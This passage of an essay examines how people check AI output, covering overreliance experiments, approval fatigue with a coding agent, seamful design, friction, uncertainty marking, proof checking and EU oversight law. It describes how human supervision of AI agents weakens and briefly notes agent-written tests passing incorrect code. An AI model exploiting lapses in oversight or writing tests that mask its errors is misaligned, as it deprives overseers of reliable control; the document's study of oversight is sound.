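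Shorter conversations can't easily explain the drop, because users refined their results more often when there was an artifact, and those who refined were generally much more likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished if it looks finished. It also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that users may test artifacts where the company can't see them. People who receive a program will often run it, which is a better check than asking Claude to defend its reasoning. The drops are also small, and they are linked to polished output, which even a tool that is hard to use can produce.

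### Trick questions with a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. Participants in their three experiments answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could use or ignore a chatbot based on GPT-4o that appeared beside the problems. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification either way.

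The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on a little over half the problems and followed 79.8 per cent of the wrong answers it gave them. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence from about 65 to 77 out of 100, even though about half its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

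The 79.8 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to give unaided. A participant who had already settled on 10 cents and then read the same answer in the chat would count as having followed it. The comparison with people who had no chatbot avoids this overcount and shows a drop of about 14 points. That is still substantial, and the average includes problems for which people never opened the chat.

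The later experiments tested two of the rival explanations. The second experiment, with 485 participants, tested time pressure by giving some people only 30 seconds for each problem. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time, at 72.3 against 74.6 per cent. Time pressure therefore did not create the habit, but it made recovering from a wrong answer harder. In pooled data from all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.7 per cent for participants overall.

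In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other participants, and accepted slightly more of the correct ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) mentions earlier research in which making verification more worthwhile also reduced overreliance. Participants evidently could have checked more than they did. However, Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so it is unclear which mattered. The feedback also gave people the experience they needed to judge how far to trust the chatbot.

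Even these participants solved only 45.5 per cent of the problems on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent of those they faced without it. The experiments show that people will follow a chatbot they have to open and ask questions, which is far more noticeable than a suggestion in grey text. But all the participants with a chatbot had the same chat window, so the experiments did not test whether a clumsier one would have made them more careful.

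### The same answer, delivered differently

A direct test would keep the answers and their errors the same and vary only how easily people get them. Several recent studies come close to this by changing when or how an answer appears.

The largest effect comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer, at random, instead of generating a new one. New answers appeared gradually and typically took 4.3 seconds, while replays typically took 0.3 seconds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Among 265 texts that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57 per cent of the time when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared all at once.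 Voters were also about 7 percentage points more likely to label it incorrect when it appeared all at once.

In this result, people judged faster answers more harshly, which counts against the claim if faster answers are smoother. But text that appears all at once may be harder to take in than text that unfolds at a comfortable pace. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and Gong that fits the claim: people accepted an AI's responses more readily when the text appeared word by word rather than line by line, because they felt more immersed in it. Yet in another experiment they cite, people relied less on an algorithm's predictions when it produced them slowly. Speed and immersion are both part of smooth use, but they don't always affect judgement in the same direction.

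The votes also don't measure checking, because visitors could label an answer incorrect without looking anything up, and they had nothing to lose if they were wrong. Many of the repeated questions were as simple as asking for the capital of France, which few people would need to check.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) observed how 240 participants used GPT-4o to write texts or give advice. The model began to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than the others did, but the delay made no difference to the behaviour the researchers logged, such as how often participants sent new prompts or copied text. Delay therefore seems able to change what people think of an answer without changing how they use it. The researchers did not plant errors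 in the answers, so the experiment can't show whether a longer wait would have led participants to catch more of them.

The best support for the claim comes from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), in which participants made decisions with an AI's advice while the program tracked their trust in it. In one version, the program forced them to pause over the advice whenever their trust was high. They then followed wrong advice or rejected right advice less often in total, and made more correct decisions. The pause made the delivery less smooth but left the advice unchanged. However, it also gave people time to think and hinted that they should, and either might have produced the improvement.

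People tend to judge a statement true if it is easy to read, and language models write fluent text whether or not it is true. In an experiment described in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers who had no other cues gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and true passages 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Making a tool harder to use might not make such readers more careful, since its sentences would be just as fluent.

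None of these experiments recorded how often people compared the AI's output with another source as the tool became easier to use. Chen and colleagues measured preferences, Tan and colleagues measured ratings and general activity, and *Adjust for Trust* measured decisions. The experiments show that delivery affects how people receive an answer even when the content stays the same, but they don't show whether people check less when a tool is easier to use.

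### Why people miss rare errors

Accuracy itself affects how many errors people catch, and it can do so even if their attention never wavers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Suppose that each answer leaves a reader with some degree of suspicion. Correct answers vary around an average suspicion of 0, and wrong ones around a higher average, *d*, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reader rejects an answer if her suspicion exceeds a threshold, *t*. If a fraction *p* of answers are wrong, a missed error costs her *M* and a needless rejection costs her *F*, she does best on average by setting the threshold at

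*t* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) ln[(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pM*)]

As errors become rarer, *p* falls and the best threshold rises. The table shows the results for *d* = 2, where wrong answers usually seem noticeably more suspicious than right ones.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors caught if a miss costs the same as a needless rejection | Errors caught if a miss costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 99% |
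| 5% | 32% | 85% |
| 1% | 10% | 58% |

The reader is equally attentive and perceptive in every row. She catches fewer errors only because she has learned that a slightly odd answer is probably right. When a missed error is no worse than a needless rejection, she is correct to let most errors through. A solicitor whose client could lose a tenancy should keep a much lower threshold, which will mean more false alarms.

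This model assumes that wrong answers arouse more suspicion than right ones. When an invented statistic looks exactly like a real one, *d* is 0, so no threshold can separate the two.

Psychologists have observed this pattern in image searches, where people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, when the targets are rare. Attention can also fade. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that people get worse at monitoring a system that rarely fails the longer they do it. The solicitor might therefore read her program's two-hundredth suggestion of the day less carefully than its tenth, regardless of how its interface works.

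People sometimes relax too much when they use AI. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applicants with help from an AI. Recruiters who had a high-quality AI read the applications less carefully and made worse decisions than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect. The AI's quality made the first group careless, but an observer who didn't know that the AIs differed in quality might have blamed the interface.

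### Programmers and their agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93 per cent of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Whether a 93 per cent approval rate is too high depends on how many requests users should have refused. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A perfect judge who refused only those would accept 99 per cent, more than the actual users do. The 70 requests that users refuse might include all 10 harmful ones or none of them. The rate therefore doesn't prove that people approve without reading, though many plausibly do. A programmer who has pressed the same key forty times in an afternoon may press it again automatically.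 If so, an interruption can become part of fluent use, and people won't necessarily check a tool more because it interrupts them.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

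Anthropic concludes that skilled users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is a serious objection to the claim that fluent use reduces scrutiny, because it suggests that counting step-by-step checks misses what experts do. A senior surgeon doesn't approve each stitch a capable junior makes, but she may notice sooner than a novice would that the operation is going badly.

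The figures do not fully establish this, however. Users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical information in only about a third of interruptions. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. An agent that doesn't stop for approval also does more in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt, whereas a beginner can refuse the agent's next request for approval. So although experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often per turn, they may not be checking each action more closely. Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The technology site The Decoder took a less favourable view of the same figures, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Nobody has counted the errors that each group missed, so it is not known whose supervision worked better.

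Part of the change looks like justified trust, with people stepping in less often because the agent fails less often. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In other cases, close supervision becomes impractical, since, as Anthropic points out, approving every step is less feasible as the number of steps grows. On its service for other companies building agents with Claude, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent in complex ones, even though mistakes in complex tasks are presumably harder to find.

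In these data, less checking may also lead to easier use. A programmer who turns off permission requests makes the agent easier to use, but she may do so because she has already decided to check less. A researcher who compared users with and without the requests would then find that easier use and less checking occur together, even if ease had no effect on how carefully anyone checked.

Programmers can check a result without having watched the steps, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Many other users have no such test. A lawyer, for example, may need nearly as much knowledge to verify a finished brief as to write it. Anthropic accepts that in such fields the move from approving steps to intervening may be slower or take a different form.

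## Designs that keep AI noticeable without stopping the work

A lawyer who drafts a brief with AI can't test it by running it, so she has to notice the AI's contributions when they matter while still getting the brief finished. Wheeler, who argues against building AI systems to go unnoticed, looks for a design that meets both needs, at what he calls the "sweet spot" between transparency and intrusion. Such a device would hold some of the user's attention without disrupting her work, much as a slightly weak clutch does for a driver who compensates and keeps driving. The user could then compare the device's verdicts with her own view. Wheeler admits that the idea is speculative, and Naeem and Hauser object that he doesn't explain how to find the sweet spot.

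### Signs, music and conversation

Wheeler's main model comes from Heidegger, who gave signs a special place among equipment because people have to notice a sign to use it. Someone who knows the weather takes a south wind as a sign of rain and becomes aware that she will have to do something about it, such as bring in the washing. Wheeler applies this to a driver looking for Edinburgh Castle, who sees a sign pointing right, takes in the direction and prepares to turn without a break in her driving. If she had thought the castle was on the left, she could notice the conflict and think about it.

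In his earlier paper, Wheeler compares an AI system that influences its user unnoticed to the background music that the Muzak Corporation supplied to American workplaces. Studies in the 1930s had found that employees were alert at some times of day and tired at others, so the company played calm music during the energetic periods and slightly livelier music during the slack ones. It also flattened the changes in pitch and volume so that people would hear the music without listening to it. Wheeler thinks designers should sometimes make AI more like music that people listen to, since a song can hold someone's attention without anything having gone wrong.

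Both models show that people can notice a thing without being disrupted by it, but they are less convincing as models of how people check it. A visitor to Edinburgh doesn't know where the castle is, so she would follow a sign that pointed the wrong way. Heidegger's sign also prompts its reader to turn rather than to question the sign. Wheeler even includes the spoken directions of map apps among his models, although the taxi driver discussed earlier follows such directions as long as nothing seems wrong.

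The architect Usman Haque goes further than Wheeler and wants people to converse with their technology. He and a colleague built a room in which a network of simple processors responded to the sounds of people moving about. The network adapted to patterns of occupancy and often sorted them into categories that a human observer would not have used. Haque proposed "conversations" between people and intelligent buildings, partly so that people could compare their own conception of a space with the machine's. Wheeler suspects that this is too intrusive, because people don't normally want misunderstandings and arguments with their devices.

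Haque wrote in 2006, long before millions of people talked to software every day. His proposal has an advantage over the road sign because a conversation can reveal the standard behind a rating. A shopper who asks a trolley how it rates food as "healthy" might learn that the rating is based on fat but not sugar. She would then know which ratings to doubt, which she couldn't learn from a green light alone. But she would have to stop shopping to ask, and she would need a reason to ask.

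### The trolley display and the hidden adviser

Wheeler's evidence for the sweet spot is a display that clips onto the handle of a supermarket trolley. When a shopper scans a product, the number of lights shows how far it has travelled, their colour shows whether it is organic, and a simple face shows how her choices compare with a social norm. According to Wheeler, shoppers found the display intuitive and said that it slowed them down but did not disturb their shopping. They scanned and compared more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy than when it was happy. He takes the slower pace as a sign that they could assess the device critically.

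Kalnikaitė, Rogers and colleagues (2011), in *How to Nudge In Situ*, tested the display in a real supermarket. Shoppers using it chose products that had travelled less than those they chose with their ordinary strategies, and felt guilty when the trolley as a whole compared badly with the norm. An article in The Week, *The grocery cart that suggests better food choices*, repeats a report that nearly 75 per cent of users were more likely to choose products with fewer food miles than when they shopped without the display.

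These results show that people can notice a device and respond to it while carrying on with what they are doing, but not that anyone checked its accuracy. Shoppers who saw an unhappy face examined more products, but they used the same display to do so, and nothing in the results suggests that they questioned its mileage figures. If the display had wrongly shown that Peruvian asparagus had traveled only ten miles, they would probably have bought it and thought they had made a good choice. Wheeler's argument requires a device whose user would catch such an error. To test for that, researchers would have had to make the display wrong some of the time.

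The display illustrates the value of limiting how much information is shown. In *Nudging the trolley in the supermarket*, Todd, Rogers and Payne (2011) warn that too much product information can distract or overwhelm hurried shoppers. Any design that adds information to help users check an AI system has the same problem.

Wheeler also discusses a study by Leon Reicherts and Yvonne Rogers (2020) of Tableau, a program that lets people turn data into charts in a few clicks, even if they are not experts in the subject. Tableau will draw any chart that fits the type of data, including unhelpful ones, and a novice may not know which to choose. Reicherts and Rogers added a conversational assistant that prompted users and guided their choice. A hidden person supplied the assistant's replies, though users believed they were talking to a machine. Reicherts and Rogers concluded that conversational interfaces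 suit problems that are new to the user or open-ended, and that ordinary graphical interfaces suit people who know what they are looking for. A profile of Reicherts by the research centre CREST describes his aim as prompts that make people "stop and think" at appropriate points.

Wheeler thinks this assistant is intrusive, and that it shows intrusion can be good design when the work is unfamiliar. He thinks the greater danger is in familiar work, where people want an interface they don't notice and won't notice if the AI behind it misjudges something. The study offers no solution for familiar work. Its prompts were also limited to helping people choose among charts, which is a different skill from spotting a wrong one.

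### Showing where a system does not fit

Engineers call a system seamless when its user can't tell where one part ends and another begins. Seamful design deliberately makes some of these joins visible. *Undoing Seamlessness* (2022) traces the idea to Mark Weiser, who is better known for wanting computers to disappear but also wanted designers to reveal complexity and error strategically. The computer scientist Matthew Chalmers and his colleagues developed it for phones, wearable computers and games. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) gives the example of wifi. If a device hides the gaps in coverage, its owner can reasonably expect a perfect signal, whereas someone who knows where the gaps are can plan around them.

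*Explainable AI Reloaded* defines a seam in AI as a mismatch between what designers assumed and how people use the system. Hiding these mismatches makes a system easier to use but can lead people to accept its output uncritically. Suppose a solicitor uses a drafting program whose developers assumed an ordinary tenancy, but her client has an unusual one. A seamful version might display a note beside "two months' notice" saying that the program had not read the lease. She would then know at once what to check, which she could not learn from a diagram of the neural network.

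A seamful system can also let its user test it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) suggests prompts that invite people to try what-if scenarios. The solicitor might change the length of the tenancy, see that the notice period stayed the same, and realise that the program had ignored the length. In an example from *Sensible AI* (2022), a doctor viewing a predicted diagnosis gets a prompt to look at similar cases with different diagnoses. Unlike a bare warning, this prompt gives her evidence she can use to question the prediction.

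No system can reveal everything about itself. *PatchLens* (2026) credits Inman and Ribes with the observation that seamful and seamless design are therefore compatible, and that designers must choose which boundaries to reveal and which to leave hidden. For someone who has to check an answer, the useful seams are presumably those that affect whether that answer is right. The solicitor, for example, needs to know that the program has not read the lease, but not which data centre it runs in.

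Developers can reveal only the mismatches they know about, and the worst errors may come from assumptions nobody realised they had made. The evidence is also limited. *Explainable AI Reloaded* describes an exercise in which participants chose seams, explained their choices and identified which user goals each seam could support. This suggests that people can find seams worth showing, but an experiment would need to plant errors to test whether seeing the seams helps users catch more errors.

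### Making the user think first

Friction is a step, delay or prompt that designers add so that the user stops to think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three kinds in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People who faced any of these obstacles followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation straight away.

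However, the participants disliked the obstacles and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the obstacles that worked. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people who most need the obstacles might gain the least from them.

Later experiments suggest that a delay alone is not enough. The waits that Tan and colleagues imposed did not change how people used a chatbot, but the forced pauses in *Adjust for Trust* improved decisions. During those pauses, people already had the advice in front of them and could think about it. People waiting for a reply have nothing to examine yet and may look at their phones instead.

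Deciding first slows the user down, but it also gives her an answer of her own to compare with the AI's. Wheeler's shopper could not notice a wrong colour if she had no opinion about the cereal. If she had to guess before she saw the colour, a mismatch would give her a reason to read the label, even if her guess was poor.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes longer for some tasks than for others. A radiologist can record her impression of a scan in a few seconds before she sees the AI's. A solicitor who had to write her own letter before she saw the program's would have no use for the program. She could instead note the most important facts beforehand, such as the notice period and the rent, and compare them with the program's draft. This would take a minute and catch the wrong notice period, but not a problem she hadn't thought to list.

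### Marking doubtful or machine-written text

If a design slows users down at every answer, most of their extra effort is wasted on answers that are right. If a system could mark the passages most likely to be wrong, users could read the rest without slowing down. Naeem and Hauser want devices to display confidence levels, which would serve the same purpose.

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so a tool can highlight the words it gave a low probability. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers who were using AI code suggestions and found no advantage over plain suggestions. A low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to continue, such as naming a variable "total" or "sum". The programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the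 tool instead highlighted the parts that a separate model expected programmers to edit.

A model can also express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with answers from what appeared to be an AI search engine. People agreed with the system less and answered more accurately when its answers opened with doubt in the first person. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. The participants still followed some of the wrong answers. Doubt helps only if the model expresses it in the right places, and the overconfident models that Margondai and colleagues describe did not.

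Marking some of an AI's suggestions as doubtful can make people less careful about the rest. In an invented example, an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 12 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only the marked suggestions catches those 12 errors. That is an improvement if she used to catch 8 by reading everything with moderate care, but she does worse than before if she used to catch 14, even though the marks pick out errors far better than chance.

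A program can instead mark all the text that came from AI. The marks would show where a sentence came from, not whether it is true. This would address the source confusion that Zindulka and colleagues found, in which people forgot within a week what a chatbot had contributed. A word processor might keep accepted suggestions in a pale colour until the writer confirmed them, so that even a month later the solicitor could see that "two months" came from the program. But the colour would disappear if she retyped the phrase, and it could not show that the program had led her to mention the late payment.

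### Working first and inspecting afterwards

Andrada and colleagues recommend that an AI system allow both fluent use and inspection, but at different times, as a driver might study her route before she sets off. In writing, the solicitor could draft with unobtrusive suggestions, then switch to a view that shows each AI-supplied phrase beside the document it came from, or with a note that it came from none. Programmers already do something similar when they review changed lines before adding them to a shared program.

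Separating writing from checking lets her compose a sentence without having to doubt it at the same time. It also gives her an occasion to check, which inline suggestions otherwise never provide. But by the time she inspects the letter, she may have based three paragraphs on the wrong notice period and be reluctant to rewrite them. Checking afterward also can't undo an email that an agent has already sent or a payment it has made to a supplier, so she would have to inspect the agent's plan before it acted.

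The larger weakness is that the solicitor has to choose to inspect. Andrada and colleagues do not test how often people would do so. A designer could make inspection compulsory by disabling the "send" button until she had opened the view. But opening the view takes one click, and she could soon learn to click without reading anything.

### When the prompt goes unnoticed too

All designs that rely on a repeated signal share this problem, which psychologists call habituation. People respond less and less to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. A programmer who approves nearly every request from her agent may come to act through the confirmation box as a carpenter acts through a hammer, which would make the box transparent by Wheeler's standards.

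In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a working week. They found that responses to a computer security warning weakened with repetition within each day and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps increasingly ignored warnings about what the apps could access. Warnings whose appearance kept changing lost much less of their effect.

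Changing a warning's appearance keeps people looking at it, but doesn't give them a reason to act on it. People also ignore warnings because most are unnecessary. In a review of hospital prescribing software, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts did not matter for the patient, so overriding them was often correct. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed thirty alerts may dismiss the thirty-first in the same way. Removing the thirty needless alerts would help her much more than changing the colour of the alerts.

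Designers therefore do better to prompt users rarely, and only when the prompt is likely to be justified. As with marking doubtful text, somebody has to predict where the errors are. This is especially hard when errors are rare. If only one answer in a thousand is wrong and nothing distinguishes it, prompts frequent enough to catch it will nearly all be false alarms.

To keep screeners attentive, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and afterwards tells the screener that the weapon was not real. An AI assistant could plant an occasional wrong figure in the same way and reveal it if the user accepted it. Users would see errors often enough to expect them, and would learn how many they miss. But a planted error left in a letter by a software fault would do harm, and many people would resent an assistant that deliberately misled them.

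### Checks that do not depend on attention

Users do not need to watch for errors that a program can detect. Software tests are the most common example. A programmer who asks an agent to write a function for calculating when a notice period ends can list some starting dates with the correct results and have the computer compare them. This check is as reliable for the thousandth result as for the first. However, the tests cover only the cases that somebody chose. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times, in which case the incorrect function will pass.

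Proof checkers give a much stronger guarantee. In a system such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. It rejects any step that does not, regardless of how reliable the author is or how persuasive the argument sounds. A formal proof can also cover infinitely many numbers, whereas testing a million would leave the rest unchecked.

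Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much attention this can save. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, part of it written with Richard Taylor, that only specialists could follow. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Nobody could have read their work attentively at that speed, but nobody needed to because a computer checked the proof.

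People still have to confirm that the checked statement is the one they care about. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, which takes one line to state, although a reader must also check that the definitions mean what they seem to mean and that nobody has added an axiom just to make the proof work. It is much harder for a claim that a bank's software is secure, because a precise definition of "secure" might run to many pages and still omit the attack that eventually succeeds. Automatic checking lets users examine the statement instead of the steps, which saves the most effort when the statement is short.

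Much of what people ask of AI has no precise specification that a program could check the result against. No program can prove that a summary kept what mattered, that a job applicant will do well, or that a letter should mention a late payment. Some tasks, though, have parts that a program can check. A program could confirm that a cited article exists, which would expose the invented paper on the extended mind, but it could not so easily confirm that the article supports the point. It could compare every figure in the solicitor's letter with the lease, if it had the lease and found the right clause. Developers can also have a second language model judge the work of the first, but different models share some errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a proof.

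### Whether an interruption needs a justification

Most arguments for friction consider the time it takes and the annoyance it causes. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, add a moral concern. They write about people who do their thinking in long conversations with AI, including many neurodivergent people, for whom a chatbot may be an unusually good place to think. Companies interrupt these conversations with reminders to take a break, end them when they grow too long, or move them to another model if the subject seems sensitive. Bye and Kuhlmann object that institutions treat these measures as ordinary product design and seldom ask what the user loses.

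They appeal to cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking without interference. If the extended mind thesis is true and the chatbot is part of the user's thinking, an interruption interferes with her mind. They maintain that the argument doesn't depend on the thesis, because even if the chatbot only supports her thinking from outside, systematically disrupting it "demands justification proportionate to what it severs".

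This standard rules out some interruptions and allows others. A note that the program has not read the lease takes the solicitor a second to read and leaves her train of thought intact, so it needs little justification. Ending a three-hour conversation in which someone has been working out an argument destroys a train of thought that she may be unable to rebuild, and a general worry about dependence seems too weak a reason to do it. Bye and Kuhlmann criticize measures against treating AI as a person and do not discuss prompts to check facts. They also accept that systems built to simulate affection for profit can exploit people.

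The case for compulsory checks is also stronger when errors would harm someone other than the user. If the solicitor turns off every prompt, her client may lose a tenancy without having agreed to that risk. If a novelist does so, any invented facts end up in her own novel, so a designer has more reason to leave the choice to her.

Bye and Kuhlmann add that the user is often uniquely placed to provide evidence about whether a system extends her thinking, supports it or harms it. She surely knows best how much an interruption disrupts her work, but her account of what she would have missed without it is less reliable. Most of the writers Jakesch and colleagues studied, for example, did not notice the slant in their assistant's suggestions. To decide whether a prompt is worth the interruption, designers need both the user's account and a tally of undetected errors.

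### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law will require some AI systems to support this kind of checking. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that lenders use to assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

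- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, for instance with a stop button.

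A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is the only specific check Article 14 prescribes; otherwise, providers can choose among seams, friction, marks and other measures.

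Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, Article 14 was to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A general chatbot or a program that completes a solicitor's sentences is not high-risk merely because its output may be wrong, so Article 14 will not apply to most of the everyday uses in which people stop noticing AI.

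Article 14 requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may achieve little. In an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning writers about a biased autocomplete did not reduce its effect on their opinions. If a provider displayed a notice about automation bias on every screen, users might stop noticing it within a week. Article 14 also requires that oversight be effective, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that the people in charge catch errors. A provider could supply this evidence by planting errors and counting how many they catch.
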